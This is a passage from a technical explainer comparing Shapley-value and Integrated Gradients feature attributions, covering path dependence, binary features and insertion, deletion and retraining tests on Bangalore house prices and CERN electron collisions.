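For example, take the original approval rule and suppose that of 100 training applicants, 50 had enough income, 50 had enough savings and 40 had both. One tree checks income first and another checks savings first, but they give every applicant the same output. If we know only that an applicant has enough income, the first tree returns 0.8, because 40 of the 50 applicants with enough income also have enough savings. The second tree returns 0.5, because it checks savings first and half of all applicants have enough. For an approved applicant, income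 therefore gets 0.45 and savings 0.15 with the first tree, and the reverse with the second. Drawing baselines from the same 100 applicants instead gives each feature 0.3 with either tree.

Filom and colleagues found the same problem with two trees that computed the same function. For a substantial part of the data, the feature with the largest share depended on which tree they explained.

### The area between two paths

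*An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (Ward, Kamkar and Budzik, 2020) shows how the difference between the attributions from any two paths depends on the function in the region between them. It uses Stokes' theorem from vector calculus, but ordinary integration is enough for two features.

Take two paths from x' to x along which x1 and x2 only increase, and suppose one path is always above the other on a graph with x1 on the horizontal axis. On each path, the share of x1 is the integral of ∂f/∂x1 as x1 increases. At any given value of x1, the two paths differ only in their value of x2. The difference between their slopes is therefore the integral, from the lower path to the upper one, of the rate at which ∂f/∂x1 changes with x2. Adding up these differences over all values of x1 gives

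share of x1 on the upper path - share of x1 on the lower path = ∬ ∂²f/∂x1∂x2 dx2 dx1,

where the double integral covers the area between the paths. The share of x2 differs by the same amount in the opposite direction, because both paths divide the same total.

Consider the volume x1^2 x2, where the side x1 is 3, the height x2 is 2 and the baseline is all zeros. The mixed second derivative is 2 x1. The straight path used by Integrated Gradients divides the rectangle between the baseline and the input into two triangles, and the integral of 2 x1 is 6 over the upper triangle and 12 over the lower one. Integrated Gradients attributes 12 to the side. Raising the height first adds the upper triangle's 6, so the side gets 18. Extending the side first subtracts the lower triangle's 12, so the side gets 0. The average of 18 and 0 is 9, which is the side's Baseline Shapley share.

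The integral over the whole rectangle is 18, which is the joint effect. For any smooth function of two features, integrating the mixed derivative over the whole rectangle, or any smaller one inside it, gives that rectangle's joint effect as defined by inclusion and exclusion. If there are no joint effects anywhere between x' and x, the mixed derivative is zero there and every path gives the same shares. Otherwise, paths that pass on different sides of a joint effect can give different shares. The logistic regression had no joint effect over its whole rectangle, but it had positive and negative ones inside, so the shares still depended on the path.

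The formula also explains the approval rule if we replace its jumps with very steep ramps. The mixed derivative is then almost zero except near the corner where the two thresholds meet, where it integrates to 1. The corner (0.5, 0.2) lies below the straight-line path, so that path gives income the full 1. The path that raises income first passes below the corner and gives income 0. Lowering the income threshold to 0.1 moves the corner above the straight-line path, so that path then gives income 0.

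Ward and colleagues also use the area between paths to explain why Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients agree on a product of two features. The mixed derivative is constant and the two triangles have equal areas, so the differences cancel.

Because the path affects how a joint effect is divided among features, one suggestion is to choose a path that reflects how cases actually change. For example, if data show which changes are likely, one could follow the most probable path.

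### Paths through regions with little data

Ward and colleagues tested how the choice of path affects explanations when two features are strongly correlated. They drew 300 points around (0, 0) and 300 around (1, 1), both spread mainly along the diagonal, and trained an ensemble of randomized trees to predict which of two classes each point belonged to. They then used Baseline Shapley and Generalized Integrated Gradients to explain the predictions for 20 points on the diagonal, with all 600 points as baselines.

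Next, they retrained the model with 25, 100 or 200 additional points spread evenly over a wider region. The added points affected what the model learned away from the diagonal but were not used as baselines.

| Added points | Baseline Shapley | Generalized Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly equal shares | Nearly equal shares |
| 25 | Shift towards the first feature | Smaller shift towards the first feature |
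| 100 | First feature's share up to more than 2 times the second's | Little further change |
| 200 | First feature's share up to 6 times the second's | Relatively stable |

They argue that Baseline Shapley is less reliable here because its hybrid inputs combine a low value of one feature with a high value of the other, and the model was trained on few such cases. The straight line stays closer to the data. They say neither method is better in general, but they recommend the straight line when there is no more meaningful path. All three had helped develop Generalized Integrated Gradients, and they worked at Zest AI, which sells credit-scoring software to lenders, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal.

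The experiment supports Ward and colleagues' point about where the methods evaluate the model, but stable shares aren't necessarily more accurate. They designed the true class probabilities to make the methods differ. Both features matter equally near the middle of the diagonal, but the first feature alone determines the class at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1). When the methods divide the change in the true probabilities from (0, 0) to (1, 1), Baseline Shapley gives the first feature all the credit, while Integrated Gradients gives each feature almost exactly half. More data away from the diagonal should have reduced the disagreement if uncertainty were its main cause, but the disagreement grew as the model learned the true pattern.

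## A yes-or-no feature beside a continuous one

Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients gave identical shares for the shop's revenue and different ones for the volume of a box. Sun and Sundararajan prove that the two methods agree on a smooth function, for every baseline and explained input, exactly when it is a multilinear function plus terms that each depend on one feature. This matters for yes-or-no features because every function of such features has a multilinear version. But a model that takes both yes-or-no and continuous features may not use that version.

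### Why the methods agree on multilinear functions

A separate term such as x1^3 is a main effect, so both methods give its whole change to its own feature. That leaves the multilinear part, for which the exponent rule provides a short proof. Measure each feature from its baseline, so that ui = xi - xi'. The product x1 x2, for example, becomes

x1' x2' + x2' u1 + x1' u2 + u1 u2.

Each feature appears at most once in each product, so every exponent is still 1. Each group of features has only one term that contains exactly its members, and that term is the group's joint effect. Integrated Gradients divides the joint effect in proportion to the exponents, so each feature in the group gets an equal share, as in Baseline Shapley.

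Sun and Sundararajan reach the same result through axioms. They show that on multilinear functions, only one method is complete and additive, gives unused features nothing, doesn't depend on the features' names, units or zero points, and never gives a negative share to a feature that increases if increasing it can't lower the output. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both meet these conditions, so they give the same shares on these functions.

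The proof that the methods disagree on all other functions uses the area between paths. For two features, the methods agree exactly when the mixed second derivative has the same integral over the triangles above and below the straight line. If this holds for every rectangle, it holds for a large rectangle and for its lower-left and upper-right quarters, which the same line crosses. Subtracting those quarters from the whole shows that the upper-left and lower-right quarters have equal integrals. Sun and Sundararajan repeat this with shifted rectangles to show that the mixed derivative must be the same everywhere. The function is therefore a constant times x1 x2, plus one term for each feature.

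With more features, the same argument applies to each pair while the others stay fixed. We can therefore test a function by differentiating it twice with respect to one feature and once with respect to another. The result must be zero for every choice of the two features. For the volume of the box, x1^2 x2, differentiating twice with respect to x1 and once with respect to x2 gives 2.

### Agreement between two particular points

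Hama, Mase and Owen (2023), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, found that Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree on some functions that fail this test. They rescale every feature so that the baseline is 0 and the explained input is 1, then prove that the methods agree on any product that applies the same differentiable function to each of its features, and on any sum of such products.

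For example, e^x1 × e^x2 rises by 6.39 as both features go from 0 to 1. The two features play identical roles and have equal values, so both methods must credit each feature with 3.19.

The two results are consistent because Sun and Sundararajan require agreement between every pair of points, while Hama and colleagues consider only one pair. If the second feature goes from 0 to 2 instead, the output rises by 19.09. Integrated Gradients gives the features 6.36 and 12.72, while Baseline Shapley gives them 7.21 and 11.88. When both features are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the second factor becomes e^(2z) while the first stays e^z, so the product no longer applies the same function to both. Hama and colleagues acknowledge that the joint terms their result covers are "still quite special", since swapping the features in such a term leaves it unchanged.

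### Filling in the values between no and yes

Suppose a lender approves any applicant who has a job (b1 = 1) or a guarantor (b2 = 1). The model's output is 0 if both features are 0, and 1 in the other three cases. Integrated Gradients needs slopes, and a function with only four possible inputs has none. We can supply them by choosing a function that is defined for all values between 0 and 1 and matches the model in the four real cases.

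Only one multilinear function of b1 and b2 equals 0 when both features are 0 and 1 when either or both are 1. It must have the form c + c1 b1 + c2 b2 + c12 b1 b2. Setting both features to 0 gives c = 0. Setting one feature at a time to 1 gives c1 = 1 and c2 = 1. With both set to 1, the output must still be 1, so c12 = -1. The function is therefore b1 + b2 - b1 b2.

The same procedure works for any number of yes-or-no features. A multilinear function of m features has 2^m coefficients, and the model has 2^m outputs, one for each combination of feature values. If we solve for the coefficients of single features first and then those of larger groups, each coefficient has only one possible value. These coefficients are the main and joint effects measured from a baseline of zeros.

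Guillermo Owen introduced this multilinear interpolation in 1972 to extend a cooperative game to players who take part with some probability. If an applicant has a job with probability 0.3 and, independently, a guarantor with probability 0.6, the chance of approval is 0.3 + 0.6 - 0.18 = 0.72, which is the function's value at (0.3, 0.6).

Since the interpolation is multilinear, Integrated Gradients applied to it gives the Shapley values of the original yes-or-no model. In the lender's case, each feature gets 0.5. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the slope for feature i at point t on the line from all zeros to all ones. It is the sum, over every group S without i, of

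t^|S| × (1 - t)^(n - 1 - |S|) × [ v(S with i) - v(S) ].

The first two factors give the probability that exactly the features in S are on when each feature other than i is on with probability t. Averaging this probability over t gives |S|! (n - |S| - 1)! / n!, the weight in the Shapley formula, because features that each switch on at a random moment between 0 and 1 do so in a random order.

The result depends on using the multilinear function. The maximum of b1 and b2 also gives the lender's four outputs, but it has no gradient where the two features are equal, and they are equal all along the line, so Integrated Gradients is undefined. The function b1 + b2 - b1^3 b2 gives the same four outputs, but Integrated Gradients then assigns 0.25 to the job and 0.75 to the guarantor.

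### Two models that no data can tell apart

Many models combine yes-or-no features with continuous ones. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a collection of small tests for attribution methods, includes a model in which a yes-or-no feature determines the weight of a continuous one. The paper's example is a credit score that weights salary differently for "old" and "young" clients.

A simpler case is an electric furnace with an on-off switch b and a dial x that sets its power from 0 to 10 kilowatts. A model predicts its power use as b x. In the baseline, the furnace is off and the dial is at 0. In the input being explained, the furnace is on and the dial is at 10. Neither change alone affects the prediction, so the entire 10 kilowatts is a joint effect. Both methods give 5 to the switch and 5 to the dial.

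Another model predicts b^3 x. Since 0^3 is 0 and 1^3 is 1, its predictions match those of b x for every setting the furnace can have. Baseline Shapley again gives 5 and 5. If Integrated Gradients treats b as an ordinary number, it follows the exponent rule and gives three quarters of the total to the switch, so the shares are 7.5 and 2.5.

Let the model be s(b) × x, where s can be any smooth curve with s(0) = 0 and s(1) = 1. The slope with respect to the dial is s(b), so the dial gets 10 times the average of s between 0 and 1, and the switch gets the rest. That average is 1/2 for b x and 1/4 for b^3 x. The shares differ because they depend on how the model behaves at values of b between 0 and 1, which the switch never takes.

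The credit score has the same problem. Suppose salary has a weight of 2 for young clients and 3 for old ones. An old client with a salary of 10 then has a score of 30, and the baseline is a young client with no salary. Let b be 0 for young clients and 1 for old ones. If the weight is written as 2 + b, both methods give 25 to salary and 5 to age. If it is written as 2 + b^3, Integrated Gradients gives 22.5 to salary and 7.5 to age, although every possible client has the same score under both formulas.

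A cube may look contrived, but a network can produce the same shares with a single rectifier. Consider

max(0, x - 30 × (1 - b)).

This equals x when the switch is on. When the switch is off, it is 0 because the dial never exceeds 10. As the input moves from baseline to explained input, the switch adds 30 to the sum inside the rectifier and the dial adds 10. Integrated Gradients divides the output in the same proportion, again giving the switch 7.5 and the dial 2.5. Replacing 30 with 100 changes these shares to 9.09 and 0.91. Both networks predict every real case perfectly, so the data provide no basis for choosing between the two constants.

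Implementation invariance requires that networks with the same outputs get the same shares. Integrated Gradients breaks this rule here if only 0 and 1 count as inputs for b, because the networks then compute the same function. If b = 0.5 also counts, they compute different functions and may have different shares.

A similar question came up with the box, because its shares depended on whether the model used the side or the area of the base. But one can measure the volume of a box with half the side, whereas a furnace switch has no half-on position at which to measure power use.

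### Casting, interpolating and jumping

In their paper on regression models, Hama and colleagues consider three ways to apply Integrated Gradients when some features are yes-or-no.

Casting treats b as a real number and leaves the model unchanged. Many machine learning models already convert such features to real numbers, so this takes no extra work. Casting is also the treatment that gives different shares for b x and b^3 x.

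Interpolating replaces the model with one that is multilinear in the yes-or-no features. With a single such feature, the new model is

g(b, x) = (1 - b) × f(0, x) + b × f(1, x).

This uses the original model only at b = 0 and b = 1. For b x, b^3 x and the rectifier, g is b x, so the shares are 5 and 5 in all three cases. The disadvantage is that many yes-or-no features require a lot of computation. With m of them, g is a weighted sum of 2^m outputs of the original model, and Integrated Gradients uses g at every point on the line. Thirty such features would require about a billion outputs per point.

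Jumping moves the continuous features gradually but switches b from 0 to 1 at one point along the way. The switch gets credit for the change in output at the jump, and the dial gets the rest. If the jump comes halfway, the dial is at 5, so power use rises from 0 to 5 when the switch goes on. It rises by another 5 as the dial moves from 5 to 10, so each feature gets 5. If the jump comes one fifth of the way along, the dial is at 2, so the switch gets 2 and the dial gets 8.

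Hama and colleagues call halfway the natural place for a single jump but note that no axiom requires it. If several yes-or-no features all jump at the midpoint, they must still do so in some order, and m features have m! orders. Averaging over the orders would remove the arbitrary choice, but the computation needed grows exponentially with m.

The choice of jump point sets how much weight each order gets. Sun and Sundararajan prove that, on a multilinear function, every path method gives the same shares as some weighted average over orders. For b x, a jump at one fifth gives weight 1/5 to moving the dial first and 4/5 to moving the switch first. Only a jump at the midpoint weights the two orders equally, as Baseline Shapley does.

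The treatments differ more if power use rises with the square of the dial setting, so that it equals b x^2 and reaches 100. The table shows the switch's share for three models.

| Method | b x (total 10) | b^3 x (total 10) | b x^2 (total 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Casting | 5 | 7.5 | 33.3 |
| Interpolating | 5 | 5 | 33.3 |
| Jumping halfway | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Jumping at one fifth | 2 | 2 | 4 |

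Interpolating removes the effect of the intermediate values of b, but the values of x between 0 and 10 still count, so Integrated Gradients does not become Baseline Shapley. This is reasonable if the dial can really take intermediate positions and the switch can't.

### Interpolating by sampling

Interpolating the switch gives it the average of the credits it would get by jumping at each point on the line. This is because the slope of g with respect to b is f(1, x) - f(0, x), the same as the credit for jumping at that point, and Integrated Gradients averages this slope over the line. For b x, a jump gives the switch between 0 and 10 depending on where it happens, and the average is 5. For b x^2, the average is 33.3.

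With several yes-or-no features, interpolating is equivalent to giving each one its own random jump point, chosen independently and uniformly along the line. This suggests a way to estimate the result with less computation, by drawing a set of random jump points, following the resulting route, recording the shares and averaging them over many draws. Each draw needs a model output before and after every jump, plus slopes for the continuous features between jumps, so the work per draw grows in proportion to m rather than 2^m.

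Researchers already use this idea for Shapley values, where every feature is either present or absent. In *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020), Okhrati and Lipani start from Owen's formula, which includes each of the other features with probability q and averages the result over q from 0 to 1. According to Liu and colleagues, Okhrati and Lipani's method takes evenly spaced values of q and samples groups of features at each one. Later work showed that its estimates are biased and proposed unbiased versions.

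Liu and colleagues try to use the samples more efficiently. If each feature is present with probability one half, nearly all the sampled groups contain about half the features. Their method samples group sizes more evenly and reweights the results to correct for this. For a data set with 121 features, the default sample size is 605 groups, while the exact calculation would involve 2^121. Their experiments attribute a model's accuracy to its features rather than explaining a single prediction, so they don't show how well sampling would work for a model such as the furnace's. They do show that if an estimate is good enough, it can be computed without the exponential number of evaluations in the exact formula.

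### Is casting good enough?

Hama and colleagues recommend casting because it is the simplest option and avoids the exponential computation that the alternatives require. In their tests, it also ranked features nearly as well as Kernel SHAP.

Casting is faster because it needs only one gradient calculation at each point on the line, which covers all the features at once. Sampled interpolation needs additional model outputs for every yes-or-no feature in every draw, and its results contain random error. But sampling makes interpolation feasible, so the case for casting is weaker than a comparison of the exact calculations suggests.

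The b^3 x example shows that accurate predictions can't rule out this behavior, though it doesn't show that trained networks usually behave this way. A good ranking is also limited reassurance, because the shares can be badly wrong while the order of the features stays the same. For example, if the dial had a large main effect, it would rank first whether the switch got 5 or 7.5.

A user can check for the problem by comparing the model's output at b = 0.5 with the average of its outputs at 0 and 1. With the dial at 10, that average is 5 for all the furnace models with a total of 10. The model b x also outputs 5 at b = 0.5, but b^3 x outputs 1.25 and the rectifier with a constant of 30 outputs 0. A large gap is a reason to interpolate or jump instead. The gap can depend on the other features, so the user should repeat the comparison at several points on the line.

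Some changes have no halfway point that a model could accept. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* lists examples from banking. Between two forecasts, a bank may replace the model's code, use a different set of loans or adopt a management adjustment. The paper recommends treating such changes as separate players in a Shapley calculation, possibly within a hybrid method that uses Integrated Gradients for the rest. Interpolating between outputs instead of inputs could serve as such a hybrid. The bank can average the forecasts of the old and new models with gradually changing weights, so it doesn't need a half-replaced model. It would still need slopes for the continuous inputs, but the paper warns that banks' systems may not provide them and often sort continuous quantities into discrete buckets.

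In their work on model-free importance, Hama and colleagues avoid fractional feature values by reweighting the cases in the data. They start with the average output over all cases and end with the average over cases similar to the explained input. Each feature has a setting z that goes from 0 to 1, and a case's weight is multiplied by 1 - z for every feature on which it differs from the explained input. They then apply Integrated Gradients to the weighted average, raising all the settings together.

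Suppose the furnace's records contain four cases, one for each combination of switch off or on and dial at 0 or 10. Only the explained case has a power use above zero, so the weighted average is

10 / [ (2 - z1) × (2 - z2) ],

where z1 is the setting for the switch and z2 the setting for the dial. It rises from 2.5 to 10, and each feature gets 3.75. The result is the same for b x and b^3 x because the method uses only recorded outputs. The weighted average isn't multilinear, but it applies the same function to z1 and z2, so by Hama and colleagues' theorem the shares equal the corresponding Shapley values.

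With real data, the match is usually only approximate, because the weighted average is one multilinear function divided by another, and such a ratio generally isn't multilinear. Hama and colleagues show that the ratio is very nearly multilinear over most of the range of settings if both the number of features is much larger than the logarithm of the number of cases and every other case differs from the explained one on a substantial fraction of the features. Like the conditional approach to absent features, the method can give a share to a feature that the model ignores.

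## House prices and particle collisions: tests on regression models

The furnace has only two features, so one can work out its shares by hand and see why they differ. For a trained network with dozens of features, nobody knows the correct shares, so researchers often test attributions indirectly. They change the features in the order a method ranks them and measure how quickly the output changes. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced such tests, called insertion and deletion, for image classifiers in 2018. Hama and colleagues adapted the tests to regression models, which predict quantities, and used them to compare Kernel SHAP with Integrated Gradients on house prices and particle collisions.

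### From a ranking to an area

A classifier's confidence usually falls towards zero as blank pixels replace an image. A regression model's output can rise and fall as baseline values replace the input features, and it may not be near zero at the start or the end. Hama and colleagues therefore compare the output with a straight line between its values at the baseline and the explained input.

The insertion test starts at the baseline and switches features to their values in the explained input, from the largest positive share to the most negative. A good ranking raises the output early, so the curve of outputs runs above the straight line. The score is the area between the curve and the line, counted as negative where the curve is below the line. The deletion test switches the features in the opposite order, and its score is the area by which the curve stays below the line. Higher scores are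 better on both tests.

In the shop example, both methods give equal shares to visits and conversion and a negative share to order value. If visits switch first and order value last, revenue goes from 100 to 150, then 225, then 180. The straight line is at 126.67 and 153.33 after the first two switches, so the insertion area is 23.33 + 71.67 = 95. In the opposite order, revenue goes from 100 to 80, then 120, then 180, and the deletion area is 80.

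A joint effect counts only once its last member has switched, as in each order that Baseline Shapley averages. The insertion area is therefore the sum, over all main and joint effects, of

effect × [ (n + 1)/2 - position of the last member to switch ].

For the shop, visits contribute 50 to the area, order value contributes 20, and the three joint effects that involve order value contribute another 25. A ranking therefore scores well if it places every member of a positive joint effect early and at least one member of a negative joint effect late.

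If a model has no joint effects, random orders score zero on average. Joint effects can move the insertion and deletion averages away from zero by equal amounts in opposite directions. For the shop, the averages are 1.67 and -1.67.

### Houses in Bangalore

The first data set lists house prices in Bangalore. Hama and colleagues trained a network on 38 features, of which only floor area and number of bedrooms were continuous. The rest were yes-or-no features, which Integrated Gradients treated as ordinary numbers.

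They explained the predicted prices of 391 houses held out of the training data. The baseline for each was another of these houses. To make the attribution challenging, they considered only houses that differed from the explained house in at least 12 features. They kept the 20 closest of these to limit unrealistic combinations of features, then chose the one whose predicted price differed most, so that there was a gap to explain.

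An exact Shapley calculation would need about 275 billion hybrid inputs for each house, so Kernel SHAP used a sample of 120,000. Integrated Gradients used 500 points on the line from the baseline to the input. The comparison also included DeepLIFT, which passes differences from the baseline back through the network layer by layer, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs around that input.

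| Method | Insertion area | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.628 | 0.423 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.572 | 0.422 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.548 | 0.425 |
| LIME | 0.499 | 0.395 |
| Gradient times input | 0.206 | 0.185 |
| Gradient alone | -0.093 | -0.098 |
| Random order | -0.020 | -0.023 |

One unit of output is 10 million rupees. The curve's average height above the line, found by dividing the area by the 38 features, is about 165,000 rupees for Kernel SHAP's insertion order and about 151,000 rupees for Integrated Gradients' order.

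The lead on insertion is small but unlikely to be due to the choice of test houses. Each average has a standard error of about 0.03, but both methods explain the same houses, so the relevant figure is the standard error of the difference, which is 0.007. On deletion, the difference of 0.001 is smaller than its standard error of 0.003. These standard errors don't measure how much retraining the network would change the results.

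The gradient alone did worse than a random order. It ignores the baseline, so it can rank a feature highly even if that feature barely changes between the two houses.

### Electron collisions at CERN

The second data set describes collisions that produced two electrons or positrons. The model predicts their invariant mass, which physicists calculate from their combined energy and momentum. Each particle has eight features: its energy, its momentum in three directions, its transverse momentum, two angular measures and its charge. All but the two charges are continuous.

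The 16 features depend heavily on one another. Transverse momentum, for example, can be calculated from two of the directional momenta. Only eight features, the directional momenta and the charges, are independent.

Hama and colleagues trained a network on 79,931 collisions and explained its predictions for 2,000 others. They again chose a nearby baseline with a very different prediction, but this time it had to differ from the input in all 16 features. With 16 features, they could calculate the Shapley values exactly from 65,536 hybrid inputs.

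Integrated Gradients had an insertion area of 18.289, 1.3 percent lower than Kernel SHAP's 18.535. Its deletion area was 16.315, 2.6 percent lower than Kernel SHAP's 16.752. Both differences are many times their standard error of 0.025, but they are small in practice.

The two methods differed more in some cases than the averages suggest. They had almost the same area for most collisions, but Kernel SHAP's was much larger for a few. In the extreme cases that Hama and colleagues examined, the methods differed greatly on one test and were similar on the other.

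### Baselines that are further away

Using a nearby baseline may have helped Integrated Gradients. As the box example showed, the two methods tend to agree more over short distances, where a smooth function is closer to multilinear. Hama and colleagues also tried two other baselines on the CERN data: another collision chosen at random, and an artificial collision with the average value of every feature.

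| Method | Nearby: insertion | Nearby: deletion | Random: insertion | Random: deletion | Average: insertion | Average: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 18.535 | 16.752 | 30.392 | 11.806 | 23.518 | 7.621 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18.289 | 16.315 | 28.430 | 10.643 | 21.549 | 6.856 |
| DeepLIFT | 18.118 | 16.646 | 26.740 | 11.485 | 21.333 | 7.305 |
| LIME | 17.319 | 15.845 | 27.008 | 10.877 | 11.892 | 1.420 |
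| Gradient times input | 7.620 | 7.940 | 14.677 | 1.839 | 21.610 | 5.957 |
| Random order | -0.380 | -0.268 | 3.795 | -3.797 | 4.242 | -4.323 |

Kernel SHAP ranked first in every comparison. Integrated Gradients was 6 to 10 percent behind it with the two new baselines, and ranked fourth on deletion with random baselines. The near tie between the two methods therefore depends partly on explaining differences between similar cases.

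The scores for random orders fit this explanation. They are close to zero with nearby baselines, but about 4 on insertion and -4 on deletion with the new ones. By the formula for the area, joint effects therefore had a larger net influence with the new baselines.

Gradient times input improves greatly with the average baseline because the network uses standardized features, whose average is zero. Each feature's value then equals its distance from the baseline, so the method multiplies that distance by the slope.

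The choice of baseline also affects how the two tests relate. The correlation between insertion and deletion areas was 0.82 for Kernel SHAP and 0.80 for Integrated Gradients with nearby baselines, but -0.28 and -0.30 with random ones. One reason is that the predicted masses are never negative but are sometimes very high, so there is more room above the straight line than below it. Hama and colleagues suggest adding the two areas when a single score is needed.

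### The cost of the lead

Kernel SHAP requires 120,000 model outputs for each house in Bangalore, compared with 500 gradient calculations for Integrated Gradients. Hama and colleagues conclude that Kernel SHAP is best overall but that Integrated Gradients is nearly as good and much faster.

With enough features, sampling error can reverse the ranking. In their later paper on model-free importance, Hama and colleagues use 1,024 yes-or-no features to explain how readily 2,000 molecules dissolve in fat rather than water. They compare cohort Shapley, a form of the conditional approach that counts similar values as equal, with its gradient version, the reweighting method from the furnace example. Both methods use only recorded cases.

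Sampling 500,000 values for cohort Shapley took 74.5 seconds per molecule and gave an insertion area of 0.149. The gradient version took about half a second and gave 0.318. When cohort Shapley used a sample small enough to run in the same time, its area was 0.052. Exact Shapley values might have scored higher than either, but there were too many features to calculate them.

### The order by Shapley value can be beaten

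The insertion and deletion tests and Baseline Shapley all evaluate the model only at hybrid inputs, while Integrated Gradients uses other points on the path from baseline to input. This could give Baseline Shapley an advantage unrelated to the quality of its explanations.

With two features, Baseline Shapley always ranks them in the best order, so Integrated Gradients can at most tie with it. The area depends on the order only through the output after the first feature is switched, which is the baseline output plus that feature's main effect. Baseline Shapley splits the joint effect equally between the features, so it ranks them by their main effects.

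For x1 + x1 x2^2 at (3, 2), with a baseline of zeros, Baseline Shapley ranks x1 first and Integrated Gradients ranks x2 first. Switching x1 first gives an output of 3, compared with 0 for x2. The straight line is at 7.5 at that point, so the insertion areas are -4.5 and -7.5, and Baseline Shapley scores higher. Integrated Gradients ranks x2 first because the output responds strongly to x2 as both features grow from the baseline, but the test never evaluates the model at those intermediate values.

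For the volume of the box, the area is -9 in either order. The test can't distinguish shares of 12 and 6 from shares of 9 and 9, although this is the simplest case in which the two rules disagree. It also can't detect a wrong total, because doubling every share leaves the order unchanged.

With three features, the Shapley order is no longer always best. Hama and colleagues construct an example with main effects of 3, 2 and 1, in which the first two features also have a negative joint effect. Suppose a gym adds 3 to the price of a flat, a pool 2 and a lift 1, but having both a gym and a pool reduces the total by 1.5. The Shapley shares are 2.25 for the gym, 1.25 for the pool and 1 for the lift.

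In the Shapley order, the added value goes from 0 to 3, 3.5 and 4.5. If the lift comes before the pool, it goes from 0 to 3, 4 and 4.5. The insertion area is 2 in the Shapley order and 2.5 in the other. Baseline Shapley assigns the pool half of the negative joint effect, but in the test the whole reduction appears as soon as both the gym and the pool are present. Putting the pool last delays that reduction and so gives a larger area. The same happens for any joint effect between -1 and -2.

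Integrated Gradients could produce the better order by accident. Let g be 1 for a gym and p be 1 for a pool, and suppose a network represents the joint effect as -1.5 g p^3. By the exponent rule, the pool gets three quarters of the reduction, which lowers its share to 0.875 and ranks it below the lift. Integrated Gradients would then rank the features better than Baseline Shapley because of how the network behaves when p is between 0 and 1, values that no real property has.

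In *TreeGrad-Ranker*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) show that ranking features by Shapley values is optimal for a linear approximation of the model, fitted to the model's outputs with every possible group of features present. The ranking can fail when joint effects make that approximation poor. They also prove that, with more than three features, the shares from any method that is linear in those outputs will, for some pairs of groups, be no better than chance at showing which group raises the output more.

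Their own method for decision trees searches directly for features that give a high output when present and a low output when absent. It ranked features significantly better than Shapley-type methods on both insertion and deletion, but it does not satisfy linearity. A method can therefore improve its score by optimizing for the test directly, without dividing joint effects any better.

### Collisions that cannot happen

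Hybrid inputs also create a problem when features depend on one another. The square of an electron's transverse momentum equals the sum of the squares of two directional momenta. Suppose these three features are 5, 3 and 4 in the collision being explained and 13, 5 and 12 in the baseline. A hybrid input can combine a transverse momentum of 13 with directional momenta of 3 and 4, which no electron can have. The network's output for this input depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

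The straight line is more realistic in this case. Its midpoint has directional momenta of 4 and 8, which would require a transverse momentum of 8.94, close to the midpoint's value of 9. With other baselines, the line can be less realistic than the hybrids. If the baseline's directional momenta were -3 and -4, with a transverse momentum of 5, the midpoint would have a transverse momentum of 5 but no momentum in either direction, which is impossible. Some hybrids of the same two collisions, such as one with directional momenta of -3 and 4, would be possible as far as these three features go.

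Hama and colleagues found that artificial inputs dominated the score in one case. With random baselines, one pair of collisions had an insertion area of more than 150 GeV, about five times the average, and a deletion area near zero. The area is a sum of the gaps at 15 hybrid inputs, so 150 GeV doesn't by itself imply an impossible mass. But it was this high because the network responded in an extraordinary way to artificial collisions between the two real ones. Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients both ranked the responsible features early, so both scored high.

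That score correctly describes the network, including its behaviour on inputs it will never encounter, but it is misleading as a guide to which features matter in real collisions.

### Scoring with real collisions only

In their model-free paper, Hama and colleagues score several methods on the CERN data without hybrid inputs. They start with the average prediction for all collisions, then narrow the group to collisions that resemble the explained one, matching on one more feature at a time in ranked order. Two values count as similar if they differ by at most 10 percent of the feature's range. A good ranking moves the group's average prediction quickly. The table compares these scores with the earlier scores, which used hybrid inputs and nearby baselines.

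| Method | Real cases: insertion | Real cases: deletion | Hybrids: insertion | Hybrids: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort Shapley | 10.213 | 9.176 | 5.807 | 5.884 |
| Gradient version of cohort Shapley | 9.726 | 8.835 | 6.077 | 6.176 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.260 | 2.192 | 18.289 | 16.315 |
| Kernel SHAP | Not calculated | Not calculated | 18.535 | 16.752 |

The ranking of the methods reverses between the two tests. Methods that use groups of real cases score best when the test also uses them, and methods that compare two inputs score best when the test switches features between two inputs. Hama and colleagues acknowledge that the test on real cases can be considered unfair to Integrated Gradients, which explains the difference between two collisions, while the score measures the difference between one collision and the average of all collisions.

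This is good evidence that the form of the test influences the result, but we would need both methods' scores on real cases to tell whether hybrid inputs favour Kernel SHAP over Integrated Gradients. Hama and colleagues left Kernel SHAP out because there were almost two million pairs of collisions to explain. They expected it to do slightly better than Integrated Gradients, based on their earlier results.

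### Retraining without the important features

Retraining a model is another way to avoid testing it on unfamiliar inputs. In the remove-and-retrain test, which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, researchers overwrite the features ranked most important in the data, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy it loses. If the ranking is good, overwriting the first few features should cause a large loss.

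Hama and colleagues applied this test only to Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients because retraining takes a lot of computation. They replaced increasing fractions of the features, using the average for continuous features and the most common value for yes-or-no features, and retrained the networks five times at each stage.

The error rose in nearly a straight line for both methods on both data sets, so removing the features ranked most important raised it about as much as removing the others. Ranking features by the absolute size of their shares and ranking them from most positive to most negative worked almost equally well. The absolute ranking should have worked better, because both large increases and large decreases matter for accuracy. On the Bangalore data, Integrated Gradients with absolute shares did better than Kernel SHAP.

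Neither method may identify the features that matter for accuracy, or the remaining features may be able to replace the missing ones. The second explanation is plausible for the collisions, where a retrained network could reconstruct transverse momentum from the directional momenta. Unlike the other tests, which concern the reasons for one prediction, this one measures the model's accuracy over many cases, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Kernel SHAP's small lead.

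### Later comparisons

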